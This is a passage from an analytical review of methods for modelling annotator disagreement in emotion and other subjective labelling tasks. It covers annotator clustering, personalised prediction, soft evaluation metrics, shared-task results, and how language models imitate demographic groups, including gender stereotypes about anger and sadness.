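| Irony | 74 | 0.586 | 0.573 | 0.597 |
| Toxicity | 334 | 0.686 | 0.666 | 0.711 |

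The multi-task model predicted the average annotator less well than a model that predicted the majority label for everyone. When each label counted equally, so that prolific annotators had more influence, the multi-task model beat the majority-label model on all three tasks. Separate outputs apparently work well for annotators who labelled many items. AART's lead is clear for offensiveness, but for irony and toxicity it is small compared with the variation between training runs.

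AART's simplicity may also limit what it can learn about a person. If its shared output layer is linear, as the description suggests, an annotator's vector shifts each label's score by the same amount for every text. The model could then learn that someone calls more tweets offensive than others do, but not that they react especially strongly to insults about religion.

Newer methods model more complex differences between annotators. Xu and Jurgens describe a 2025 design in which one network generates a small set of additional weights, called a LoRA adapter, for each annotator. The adapter modifies a large language model without retraining all of it.

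### Clusters of annotators who agree

Another option is to group similar annotators and model each group as if it were one person. *Beyond Majority Voting*, from May 2026, tests this on sentiment, emotion and hate speech, using 40 datasets in 18 languages. The procedure has six steps:

1. The researchers put the labels in a table with a row for each annotator and a column for each text, leaving gaps where someone did not label a text.
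2. They measure how well each pair of annotators agrees on the texts that both labelled. For emotion, they divide the number of labels both people chose by the number that either chose. If one marks anger and sadness and the other only anger, the result is 1/2. Where annotators can choose only one label, they use Cohen's kappa.
3. They subtract the agreement from 1 to get a distance, so people who often agree are close together.
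4. An algorithm called k-means puts each annotator in the cluster with the nearest centre, recalculates the centres, and repeats these steps until the clusters stop changing. The number of clusters is usually three, the smallest number of annotators that any text has.
5. Within each cluster, the researchers merge the labels by majority vote. In the emotion data, they keep all the labels if there is a tie.
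6. They train models with one set of labels per cluster and let the clusters' predictions vote on the final answer.

Clustering annotators makes sense only if a dataset has more annotators in total than per text. This was true of 15 of the 40 datasets, five of them about emotion. In the other 25, each annotator formed a cluster of one. The table gives macro-F1 for the five emotion datasets, measured against majority labels.

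| Language (annotators) | Majority-label model | Individuals: separate models | Individuals: multi-label | Individuals: multi-task | Clusters: separate models | Clusters: multi-label | Clusters: multi-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (82) | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Hausa (7) | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Oromo (6) | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
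| Somali (6) | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Tigrinya (6) | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Clustering helped the separate models most, because each model then had more labels to learn from. It also saves memory. The model for the African languages takes up 2.24 gigabytes, so keeping a separate copy for each annotator soon becomes impractical. But modelling individuals with the multi-label design gave the best average. For emotion, at least, these figures do not support the paper's general conclusion that clustering beats individual modelling.

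The English score increased from 0.46 to 0.60, but the comparison is doubtful. The scores for the majority-label and individual multi-task models equal the averages from Davani and colleagues' GoEmotions experiment, which used BERT. The cluster models used a different language model, XLM-RoBERTa, which may account for some of the increase.

Across the 14 emotion datasets with reported results, the multi-task design averaged 0.49, compared with 0.45 for the majority-label model, and it came first in eight. Nine of the 14 had no real clusters, so this result mainly supports giving each annotator a separate output.

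Some of the majority-label models may also have failed to train properly. In the Nigerian Pidgin sentiment data, 55% of texts are negative. A program that always predicted "negative" would have a macro-F1 of about 0.24, and the majority-label model scored 0.235. The score for Mozambican Portuguese also matches that of always predicting the most common label. Clustering raised the scores in these two languages to 0.72 and 0.66, but from baseline models that had apparently learned almost nothing. This check does not work for the emotion scores, although the researchers used the same training settings throughout.

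All these scores measure how well a method predicts the majority label. A model that correctly predicted a minority's answers would score no higher if the minority still lost the final vote. The clusters' votes also count equally whatever their size, so two small clusters can outvote one containing most of the annotators.

### Predicting one reader's reaction

Some applications need to predict how a particular reader will feel. A social media filter, for example, could hide a post only from the users it would upset. Miłkowski and colleagues trained a model to predict individual reactions using the Polish reviews, whose readers had rated their own feelings.

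They summarized each reader in ten numbers, one for each rating scale, which they call Personal Emotional Bias. For each scale, the formula is

bias = average over the reader's earlier texts of (reader's rating − average rating) / standard deviation of the ratings

Suppose a reader has rated three reviews for sadness:

| Review | Reader's rating | Average rating | Standard deviation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
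| A | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | +1.0 |
| B | 2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| C | 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | +1.5 |

The reader's bias for sadness is +0.83, so they usually report more sadness than other people do. The model receives these numbers together with the text.

Miłkowski and colleagues tested the model on readers and reviews that were not in the training data. They calculated each new reader's bias from that reader's ratings of other reviews. The table shows how much of the variance in ratings the best model explained.

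| What the model received | All ten ratings | Anger | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 13.2% | 20.0% | 1.0% |
| Text and demographics | 14.4% | 20.5% | 2.8% |
| Bias only | 32.3% | 23.7% | 43.2% |
| Text and bias | 46.0% | 44.6% | 45.0% |
| Text, demographics and bias | 45.6% | 44.4% | 44.4% |

Demographics improved the predictions only slightly, and not at all once the model accounted for each reader's bias. The review barely helped predict surprise, while the reader's earlier ratings explained 43% of the variance.

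The text alone explains 13.2% and the bias alone explains 32.3%, a total of 45.5%, and together they explain 46.0%. If the model had learned which reviews affect a particular reader, the combined figure would probably be well above the sum. The model seems to have learned mainly that some people give higher ratings than others. Those people may feel more strongly or just prefer higher numbers, and Miłkowski and colleagues acknowledge that some respondents may have misunderstood the scale.

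*Human-centered neural reasoning for subjective content processing* extends this approach to five models and 14 tasks involving offensive, emotional and humorous texts. Personalized models did better than general ones on every task. The personal biases the models learned correlated strongly with biases calculated with a formula, so a simple average of past ratings may capture much of what a more complicated model learns about a person.

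Developers can also personalize a large language model's predictions by changing its instructions instead of its weights. *Discrete Prompt Tuning via Recursive Utilization of Black-box Multimodal Large Language Model* (2025) applies this approach to the emotions people see in images. The method repeatedly rewrites the prompt and checks how well each version reproduces one user's labels for a set of training images. In the published examples, it matched different users' labels for the same image, while most alternatives gave every user the same label. However, a few selected images are weak evidence, and the method may not work as well for text.

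### What a new user has to provide

| Method | What it needs from a new user |
|---|---|
| Soft labels | nothing, but everyone gets the same prediction |
| One model per annotator | enough labels to train a complete model |
| Shared encoder with separate outputs | enough labels to train an output layer, with several examples of each emotion |
| Annotator embedding | some labels, and further training to fit a new vector |
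| Clusters | labels for some texts that existing annotators have also labelled |
| Personal Emotional Bias | ratings of a few texts that other people have rated |
| Demographic embedding, as in Sanghani and colleagues' model | details such as age and gender, but no labels |
| Prompt tuning | labels for a set of training examples |

When this information was missing in Deng and colleagues' experiments, using both embeddings gave worse predictions than using the text alone. The difference was slight for new GoEmotions annotators, but in the sentiment data accuracy fell from 43.9% to 37.9%.

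A short questionnaire could solve much of this problem. In the Polish study, even one earlier rating improved the predictions, and most of the benefit came from the first five to seven texts. When a reader rated only one to three texts, the texts that other readers had disagreed about most were more useful than random ones.

A questionnaire works only if people answer it carefully. Mokhberian and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not separate carelessness from real disagreement, and Personal Emotional Bias has the same weakness. With only five ratings, a user who clicks at random can look like someone with unusual feelings.

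## How is a model tested when there is no single right label?

An ordinary test compares a model's output with one label per text, so it cannot reward a model for predicting that readers disagree. Suppose that 60% of annotators see anger in a text, which makes "anger" the majority label. One model gives anger a probability of 0.95 and another gives it 0.55. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, both models answer "anger" and are marked correct. Soft scores compare the prediction with the annotators' vote shares, so the second model scores better because 0.55 is closer to 0.60.

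| | Model predicts 0.95 | Model predicts 0.55 | Perfect prediction, 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | right | right | right |
| Cross-entropy | 1.23 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Manhattan distance | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 |

Developers also use cross-entropy as a training loss. Manhattan distance adds up the differences for each possible answer. The first model is off by 0.35 for "anger" and 0.35 for "no anger", so its distance is 0.70.

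Even a perfect prediction has a cross-entropy of 0.67 here, but it would have 0 for a text on which everybody agrees, so a dataset full of disputed texts produces worse scores however good the model is. Some researchers therefore subtract this minimum to get the KL divergence, which is 0.56 for the first model and 0.005 for the second. Cross-entropy also has no upper limit, so a few very overconfident predictions can dominate an average. If the first model raised its prediction from 0.95 to 0.999, its cross-entropy would more than double, to 2.76, while its Manhattan distance would only rise from 0.70 to 0.80.

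Ratings need another measure, because some wrong ratings are closer than others to the ones people gave. In an example from *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), four people rated the sarcasm of the reply "hi" from 1 to 6 and chose 1, 1, 2 and 3. If one model predicts that everybody will choose 4 and another predicts that everybody will choose 6, both have a Manhattan distance of 2, the maximum. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the predicted ratings would have to move along the scale, on average, to match the real ones. It is 2.25 for the first model and 4.25 for the second.

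A model with a good soft score can still make bad decisions. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about soft scores in general. For the angry text, a model that predicts 0.45 has a better Manhattan distance (0.30) than the one that predicts 0.95, but a filter with a cut-off of 0.5 would treat the text as free of anger, even though most annotators found it angry.

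### How many annotators does a soft score need?

Vote shares from a small panel are inexact. If 60% of all potential readers see anger, a model that predicts exactly 0.6 will have an average Manhattan distance of 0.46 when three random annotators supply the test label, 0.33 with five and about 0.11 with fifty. No model can remove this part of the error, and most emotion datasets have only three to five annotators per text.

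*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) avoided this problem by using 3,113 sentence pairs with 100 annotators each. The task was natural language inference, not emotion. One model learned from majority labels, another from the vote shares, and a third from majority labels with label smoothing, which adds the same amount of doubt to every label and needs no extra annotation. The table shows the smoothing result with the best KL divergence among the five strengths Kohli tried.

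| Training labels | Accuracy | KL divergence (lower is better) | Entropy correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.769 | 0.226 | 0.487 |
| Majority with smoothing | 0.764 | 0.175 | 0.483 |
| Vote shares | 0.778 | 0.136 | 0.643 |

The last column, entropy correlation, shows whether the model is most uncertain about the texts that divide people most. Smoothing achieved more than half of the improvement in KL divergence without any additional annotators, but it did not improve the entropy correlation. A model can therefore improve one soft score just by being less confident about every text, so a test should also measure whether the model is more uncertain about the texts people disagree on.

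The two measures also require different amounts of data. When Kohli trained a model on vote shares from only 10 annotators per pair, it achieved 87% to 95% of the improvement in KL divergence that 100 annotators gave. The entropy correlation needed about 20 to 50 annotators per pair. Kohli expects these numbers to differ for other tasks.

Developers who check whether a model's confidence is justified can also reach the wrong conclusion. The standard check, expected calibration error, compares confidence with the majority label. If 62% of people choose an answer and the model gives it a probability of 0.62, the check counts the model as underconfident. The model trained on majority labels looked best on this check, with an error of 0.036 against 0.098 for the model trained on vote shares. When confidence was compared with the annotators' vote shares instead, the model trained on vote shares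 had the lower error (0.031 against 0.090).

### Hard and soft scores for the same emotion labels

Ohman and Koufakou compared both kinds of score using emotion annotations of *The Old Man and the Sea*. They trained BERT on hard labels, on vote shares, and on vote shares weighted by how strongly the annotators rated each emotion.

| Training labels | Macro-F1 (higher is better) | Cross-entropy with soft labels (lower is better) |
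|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.616 | 0.681 |
| Vote shares | 0.589 | 0.577 |
| Vote shares weighted by strength | 0.607 | 0.548 |

The model trained on hard labels had the best F1 score, but both soft-label models matched the spread of judgements better, partly because each measure favours models trained on the kind of label it uses. An emotion needs only one annotator's vote to count as a hard label, but a model trained on vote shares learns to give such an emotion a low probability, which lowers its F1 score unless the cut-off is very low. The researchers chose the cut-off that gave each model its best F1 score. This cut-off was 0.10 for both soft-label models and 0.35 for the hard-label model.

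The differences in F1 are small, and the researchers trained each model only once. Each passage had labels from about two annotators on average, so most vote shares could only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Weighting by strength no longer improved cross-entropy when they left out the annotator with many blanks (0.578, against 0.564 for plain vote shares). The experiment supports choosing the score according to the purpose, but it provides little evidence of how large the trade-off would be with more annotators.

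### When the 60% are one group

A soft score can also be perfect even when a model has missed the most important pattern. Suppose the 60% who see anger come from a panel of 60 younger and 40 older people. In one case, all the younger people and none of the older ones see it. In the other, 60% of each group see it. The table gives the Manhattan distance for a model that predicts 0.6 for everyone.

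| Compared with the answers of | All younger people see anger, no older people do | 60% of each group see anger |
|---|---|---|
| The whole panel | 0 | 0 |
| Younger people | 0.8 | 0 |
| Older people | 1.2 | 0 |

Researchers can also ask the model to predict every annotator's answer and count the mistakes. Suppose 60% of annotators label a text "anger" and 40% choose something else. A model that predicts "anger" for everyone is wrong about 40% of them, whether or not the disagreement follows age. But if all the younger annotators chose "anger" and all the older ones didn't, the model is wrong about every older person and no younger ones. Only separate scores for each group reveal this difference.

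A model's score also depends on whether each answer or each person counts equally, as in the tests of AART. If each person counts equally, people with only a few test answers get the same weight as everyone else, even though their scores are unreliable.

### The Learning with Disagreements competition

The best-known tests of this kind are the Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi) shared tasks, competitions in which teams train models on the same data and submit predictions for hidden labels. Fifteen teams submitted predictions to the third one, held in 2025. In one task, models predicted the vote shares for each text, and in the other, they predicted each annotator's answer.

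| Dataset | Question | Texts | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational Sarcasm Corpus | how sarcastic is the reply, from 1 to 6? | 7,036 | 872 |
| MultiPICo, in nine languages | is the reply ironic? | 18,778 | 506 |
| Paraphrase data | how close in meaning are two questions, from −5 to 5? | 500 | 4 |
| VariErr NLI | does one statement follow from another? | 500 | 4 |

None of the four concerns emotion, and the earlier competitions did not cover it either. The only subjective task in 2021 was humour, and the 2023 edition covered offensive and hateful language. A high rank is therefore only indirect evidence that a method would work for emotion labels.

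The next table shows results for the two datasets with many annotators. Lower scores are better throughout. For individual answers, the sarcasm score is the average error as a share of the scale, and the irony score is the share of wrong predictions.

| System | Sarcasm: vote shares | Irony: vote shares | Sarcasm: individuals | Irony: individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.746 | 0.422 | 0.156 | 0.289 |
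| DeMeVa | 0.792 | 0.469 | 0.172 | 0.300 |
| McMaster | 0.803 | 0.439 | 0.213 | 0.311 |
| twinhter | 0.835 | 0.447 | 0.228 | 0.319 |
| Always the most common answer | 1.170 | 0.518 | 0.239 | 0.316 |

Opt-ICL, the overall winner, is a large language model that its developers trained further on more than 40 datasets in which annotators disagreed, and then on each competition dataset. To predict a person's answer, it received as many of that person's earlier answers as would fit in the prompt. Those examples greatly improved its predictions, while demographic details made almost no difference. The three leading systems all predicted individual answers, then combined them into vote shares.

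For irony, even the winning system mispredicted 28.9% of individual answers, only 2.7 percentage points better than always predicting the most common answer. No other system did significantly better than that baseline. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of annotators made the task difficult. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the sarcasm data has more annotators and fewer answers from each, yet Opt-ICL reduced the error there by about a third. The six-point sarcasm scale probably gives a model more to learn about a person's habits, such as a preference for low numbers, than the yes-or-no irony question does.

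Results were much better for the two small datasets. On VariErr NLI, twinhter had an error rate of 0.124, compared with 0.345 for the simple rule. But the same four people labelled every text, and the leading systems also used the annotators' written explanations of their answers. Ordinary emotion datasets don't include such explanations.

Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, examined the errors of their second-place system, which gave GPT-4o ten of an annotator's earlier answers instead of training it further. The system reproduced some personal habits well, such as one annotator's frequent use of 0 on the paraphrase scale. But the models they tested often predicted that everyone would agree when a text looked straightforward. In one exchange, someone reminisced about old Indian coins and another person replied, "How old are you?" More than half of the annotators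 found this ironic, although nothing in the wording makes that obvious.

### Testing on people the model has never met

Every annotator in the competition's test data had also contributed to its training data, but a commercial product has to work for people who labelled none of its training data. *PERSEVAL* (Lo, Casola and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that separates annotators, whose labels train the model, from users, whose labels test it.

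In the strictest version of the test, the model receives only a user's recorded traits, such as age group and nationality. In other versions, it also receives a few of the user's own labels, during training or afterwards. By default, Lo and colleagues remove every test text from the training data. Otherwise, a model could do well on a new user by reproducing other people's labels for the same text.

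They calculate F1 scores for all answers together, and average scores across users, texts and demographic groups. The table shows the average F1 score per user for RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. The last column gives the results when the model received an ID number and a few labels for each user, but no traits.

| Dataset | Text only | Text and traits | Text and a few of the user's labels |
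|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 0.538 | 0.527 | 0.518 |
| Abusive language about Brexit | 0.519 | 0.524 | 0.484 |
| Hate speech | 0.642 | 0.640 | 0.643 |
| Offensiveness | 0.591 | no traits available | 0.597 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 0.311 | 0.391 | 0.424 |

Lo and colleagues conclude that demographic traits help, but only the chatbot data shows a clear gain, and that gain depends on how the model is tested. When training included the same conversations labelled by other people, the score from text alone rose to 0.448, and adding traits lowered it slightly to 0.439. When the conversations and users were both new, traits may have made up for the missing answers from other people. The Brexit results are also weak evidence because that dataset has only six annotators.

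Language models made better use of a user's earlier labels. Lo and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral five relevant examples from each user, which raised the overall F1 score in seven of the ten combinations of model and dataset. On the Brexit data, however, the examples lowered Llama's score from 0.502 to 0.330.

The main results can hide unequal performance because they average the F1 scores of all the groups for each trait. If a model scored 0.70 for men and 0.40 for women, the table would show 0.55 for gender, the same as for a model that scored 0.55 for both, so a developer would need the separate scores to see the difference. In a further analysis, Lo and colleagues compared groups directly and found that the language models' answers about Brexit posts resembled those of annotators from the targeted group more than those of the other annotators.

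PERSEVAL contains no emotion dataset either. Its design would suit one if each text had labels from enough people and the dataset included some information about those people.

### Whose answers are hardest to predict?

In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets and measured the error in predicting each annotator's labels. They wanted to know whether models do worse for people who often disagree with others, and for people who gave few labels.

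An annotator's disagreement score is the share of other people who gave the same text a different rating, averaged over texts. If four others rated a text and three chose a different number, the score for that text is 0.75. The error is the average squared difference between predicted and real ratings, divided by the square of the scale's range so that different scales can be compared. The researchers compared annotators only within the same dataset and algorithm.

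For each standard deviation of additional disagreement, the error rose by 0.025 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033). On a scale from 0 to 100, this adds 250 to the average squared error, so predictions that are off by about 20 points for a typical annotator would be off by about 25 for someone one standard deviation further from the others. The effect is moderate, but it remained when the researchers left out any one of the six families of algorithms and when they varied the mix of datasets.

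The number of labels a person had given made no significant difference, which seems surprising for models that are supposed to learn about individuals. This is possibly because the first few labels provide most of the information these models can use, as in the Polish study. Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that people who withhold data will probably not get much worse predictions. But their study did not test the effect of removing labels from the same person, and people who label a lot may differ from those who label little.

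The result about disagreement has more than one explanation. A model that leans towards the average will be less accurate both for annotators with consistent but unusual views and for annotators who click at random, and the disagreement score does not distinguish between them. The score also counts ratings of 50 and 51 on a 100-point scale as disagreement, just as it does ratings of 0 and 100.

Lowmanstone and colleagues advise dataset creators who want accurate models to write annotation guidelines that increase agreement. But when annotators disagree because they feel differently, stricter guidelines would improve the model's score by removing the opinions that perspectivists want to keep.

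The study excluded GoEmotions because its annotators chose categories instead of giving ratings. It included 14 sets of ratings for single emotions. Six come from the news headlines that Biester and colleagues had analysed for gender differences, and eight from the public sample of 100 Polish reviews. The main result combines these ratings with data on hate speech, politeness and other subjects, so it gives no separate estimate for emotion.

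A minority opinion in this study is one that few annotators hold, whatever their demographic group. The algorithms used no demographic information, and the researchers did not compare errors by age, gender or ethnicity. Suppose one in five women and one in five men find a certain kind of joke sad, and a model always predicts that people will find it funny. Its error rate is 20% for both genders, so a comparison by gender would show no difference, even though the model is wrong about the same fifth of people every time. Conversely, predictions may be very accurate for a small ethnic group whose members mostly answer like everyone else.

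## Can a language model answer for annotators from different groups?

Collecting 50 answers per text from each of several groups is expensive, so some researchers ask a language model to imitate the groups instead. In sociodemographic prompting, they tell the model to answer as a person of a given age, gender, ethnicity or other group would. For the invented comment about the late phone call, the prompt might be:

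> You are a 64-year-old Black woman with a college degree. Which of these emotions does the comment express: joy, relief, annoyance, sadness, disappointment? "My brother finally called. Three weeks late, but he called."

A model can give thousands of such answers at little cost. For *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024), Schäfer, Combs and colleagues spent $54 on GPT-4o and $60 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and each model rated more than 5,000 messages several times.

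Whether the answers are useful depends on three things:

- whose labels the model matches when the prompt names no group
- whether naming a group moves the model's answers closer to that group's
- whether the movement follows a real difference between groups or a stereotype.

A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. In this invented example, people and a model rate the anger in a set of texts on a scale of 1 to 5.

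| Group | People's average | Model, no group named | Model, group named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger people | 2.8 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Older people | 3.2 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Naming the group in the prompt reduces the model's error from 0.8 to 0.4 for younger people and from 1.2 to 0.2 for older people. But the model then predicts that younger people see more anger than older people, when in fact older people see more. The prompts helped only because the model's original ratings were too low and any description of a person raised them.

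### Whose ratings does a model match by default?

The main studies of this question used ratings of politeness and offensiveness, not emotion. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Choi and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models with the annotators of POPQUORN, the American dataset by Pei and Jurgens. For politeness, all nine models were closer to White annotators' average ratings than to those of Black or Asian annotators. GPT-4's error was 0.11 points larger for Black annotators and 0.17 larger for Asian annotators than for White annotators.

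The offensiveness results are less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. Six models were significantly further from Black annotators than from White ones, two showed no significant difference, and one was closer to Black annotators. Differences between men and women were small in both tasks.

Some of the gap probably comes from how many ratings each group gave, as in the comparison by Ding and colleagues. White annotators supplied about three quarters of the offensiveness ratings, or six to seven per comment. Comments rated by Black annotators had, on average, fewer than two ratings from them, so Black annotators' average scores were noisier and harder to match.

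Schäfer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the models with individual annotators from the same dataset. GPT-4o's and Claude's ratings were still further from Black annotators' ratings than from White annotators', by about 0.2 points for offensiveness and 0.15 for politeness. For offensiveness, the distance also grew by about 0.01 points with each year of an annotator's age. Gender made no significant difference.

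The largest gap in this study is also the least reliable, because only about four people without a high school diploma rated the emails. For politeness, both models were 0.34 to 0.57 points further from these people's ratings than from everybody else's. Schäfer and colleagues stress that the effects are small and that demographics explain little of the distance between models and annotators.

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested 23 open models. They took the probability each model gave to each of the five possible ratings and used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far these probabilities were from the spread of a group's real answers. The models were closest to White and college-educated annotators. Among models trained to follow instructions, the average gap between White and Black annotators was about 0.19 points. With equal numbers of annotators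 per group, the gaps shrank, but these models were still closest to White annotators.

Three studies with different methods therefore agree about race, but they are not independent because all of them use POPQUORN, in which only about 32 Black people rated offensiveness. Occhipinti and colleagues added only one other dataset, of tweets rated for intimacy. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) used different data, on content moderation, and found that the groups a model resembles vary by model.

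### Does naming a group bring the model closer to it?

Sun and colleagues added a group to the question, asking for example how offensive a Black person would find a text. The table shows how this changed the errors of six of the models in predicting Black annotators' ratings. A negative number means the prediction improved.

| Model | Change in error: offensiveness | Change in error: politeness | Offensiveness prompts without a valid rating |
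|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −0.18 | +0.03 | 71% |
| FLAN-UL2 | −0.13 | −0.03 | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | +0.06 (not significant) | +0.13 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.06 | +0.02 (not significant) | 0.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.27 | +0.15 | 1.3% |
| Mistral 7B | +0.31 | +0.04 | 24% |

GPT-3.5 seems to improve most on offensiveness, but it gave no valid rating for 71% of the comments when the prompt mentioned a Black person, compared with 1.3% when the prompt mentioned no group. Safety training probably made it avoid such questions. The comments it did rate may have been easier.

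If a model's ratings change when demographics are added to the prompt, this is also only weak evidence that the model used them. Schäfer and colleagues tested this with placebo prompts, which described the annotator's height, zodiac sign, house number and favourite colour. These irrelevant details also changed the ratings, sometimes by more than demographics did. Adding demographics changed GPT-4o's ratings by an average of 0.19 points for offensiveness and 0.25 for politeness, but much of this change may come from adding any description at all.

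The researchers still see a difference between demographic details and zodiac signs or house numbers, because no sign or number had a consistent effect. Claude's politeness ratings changed more as the age in the prompt rose, by 0.16 points for people aged 18 to 24 and by 0.26 points for people over 65. These figures don't include the direction of the change, so Claude's ratings may have moved towards older people's real ratings or away from them.

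### How many details should the prompt contain?

Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, conclude that a developer who knows eight details about an annotator gets the best results by putting one to three well-chosen ones in the prompt, rather than all eight. They tested every combination of the available details on five tasks, using five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters.

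On toxicity, Mistral's agreement with annotators, measured with a version of kappa for rating scales, was 0.276 without demographics in the prompt. It was 0.323 when the prompt gave the annotator's LGBTQ status and political affiliation, but 0.271 with all eight demographic details. On politeness, four of the five models did best without demographics.

The comparison favours short descriptions because there are 92 ways to choose one to three details out of eight, but only one way to choose all eight. The best of 92 prompts will usually beat a single prompt even if the number of details makes no difference. The full set was also sometimes better than no details, and it raised Qwen's agreement on toxicity from 0.157 to 0.240.

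One of the five tasks concerned emotion. The table shows how often each model gave the right emotion out of seven.

| Details in the prompt | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B | DeepSeek-R1 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 56.0% | 60.3% | 35.7% | 48.3% |
| Age | 68.7% | 55.5% | 64.1% | 31.8% | 61.1% |
| Gender | 65.4% | 53.5% | 61.1% | 31.7% | 60.7% |
| Country | 47.4% | 42.7% | 62.5% | 32.5% | 57.1% |
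| Father's occupation | 46.3% | 45.7% | 59.1% | 29.9% | 59.1% |
| All seven details | 62.6% | 55.4% | 62.3% | 30.1% | 60.1% |

Adding age to the prompt improves Mistral's result by 12.9 percentage points, father's occupation by 10.8, and religion, the least useful detail, by 7.9. Every demographic prompt makes Gemma and DeepSeek worse. Since all the details help Mistral, its gain with age probably comes from the prompt's wording rather than from age itself. The prompt without demographics asks for the emotion of the text, while the demographic prompts ask how a certain kind of person would rate it, and Mistral may do better when the prompt describes a person. A placebo prompt like those of Schäfer and colleagues would test this.

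The advice to use one to three demographic details does not fit these emotion results well. Llama did best with four or five, and Gemma did better with the full set than with most single details. A developer would gain more by switching models, since Gemma without any demographics scored 11 points higher than Mistral's best result.

A larger problem with treating this experiment as a test of simulated annotators is that it includes no judgements by readers from different groups for the model to imitate. The texts come from ISEAR, an international survey in which people described situations where they had felt anger, disgust, fear, guilt, joy, sadness or shame. Each label is the emotion the writer reported, and the age and gender are also the writer's. The experiment therefore tests whether a model predicts writers' emotions better when given their age and gender.

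The survey also asked for all seven emotions, so each makes up about a seventh of the data. Knowing that a writer is 20 or comes from Brazil, by itself, gives a model almost no information about which emotion is more likely. Such details can help only if people of different ages or countries respond to the same event with different emotions.

Kamruzzaman and colleagues also looked for a way to predict which details would help. The details that best predicted people's labels did not reliably improve the models. The researchers propose that a detail helps when the groups it separates react to the same words in similar ways, and report that men and women react in opposite ways in the sentiment data (a correlation of −0.63 between their word weights). This figure may exaggerate the conflict, because their classifier gives each word a shared weight and then adjusts it separately for men and women.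 With only two groups, an upward adjustment for one tends to come with a downward adjustment for the other.

### Who gains and who loses?

An average over all groups can hide opposite effects, so Occhipinti and colleagues calculated a separate effect for naming each group. They tested 11 models, each in a base version trained only to continue text and an instruction-tuned version trained further to follow requests.

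For base models, naming a group brought the ratings closer to the real ones for every group. For instruction-tuned models, it brought them closer for White people, men, and people with a high school diploma or a college degree, but moved them further away for Black people, Asian people, women, and people with graduate degrees. The match worsened most for offensiveness, where telling the models to answer as a Black person moved their ratings about 0.3 points further from those of Black annotators. For Black women, the gap grew by about 0.35 points.

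The researchers summarize this as helping majority groups and hurting minority groups. That summary fits the results for race better than those for education, where people with only a high school diploma gained and those with graduate degrees lost.

Occhipinti and colleagues compared each group's real difference from the overall average with the change that naming the group produced in the models' ratings. The table gives some of their results for instruction-tuned models, converted to points on the five-point scale.

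| Task and group | Real difference from the average | Change when the prompt names the group |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black people | +0.21 | +0.32 |
| Offensiveness, women | +0.01 | +0.16 |
| Offensiveness, White people | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| Politeness, Asian people | −0.11 | +0.12 |
| Politeness, Black people | +0.11 | +0.01 |
| Politeness, White people | 0.00 | +0.20 |

The models exaggerated a real difference for Black annotators, showed a difference for women that doesn't exist, and reversed the one for Asian annotators. As in the made-up example about anger, the models' politeness ratings were too low when the prompt named no group, averaging about 2.5 compared with 3.3 for people. Naming almost any group raised the ratings and so improved the match. Only 5 of the 11 groups moved in the direction in which they really differ, about as many as expected by chance.

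Occhipinti and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning explains the difference, because it is all that separates the two models in each pair. But the base models also started about 0.3 points further from people's ratings, so they had more room to improve. Larger models matched people better overall, though naming a group helped them no more than it helped small ones.

Imitation seems to be least accurate for the groups that developers most want to add. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) also reports that prompting a model to imitate a group often fails for the groups it is meant to represent. The paper proposes treating the model's answers as rough estimates and correcting them with human labels. More of these labels would come from the groups that the model predicts worst. This could save money, but people from those groups would have to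 do more of the work, and the method estimates only group averages.

### Angry men and sad women

Two studies tested directly for stereotypes about emotion by using events from ISEAR and changing only the person in the prompt.

Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024), in *Angry Men, Sad Women*, told GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three versions of Llama 2 to take the role of a man or a woman and name the main emotion they would feel in each of 7,586 situations. With three wordings of the prompt, this produced 212,936 usable answers. The models chose anger 13,173 times for men and 7,042 times for women, and sadness 6,886 times for men and 10,635 times for women. Answers for men and women differed in the same direction in all five models. The largest Llama model chose anger about five times as often for men as for women, while Mistral showed the smallest differences.

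One of the situations was a serious argument with someone dear. A Llama model chose "anger" when answering as a man and "sadness" when answering as a woman. The woman who had described this argument in the survey had felt angry.

The researchers restricted one model, Llama 2 13B, to the seven emotions in the survey so that they could check its answers against what the writers had reported.

| Role | Angry texts found | "Anger" answers that were right | Sad texts found | "Sadness" answers that were right |
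|---|---|---|---|---|
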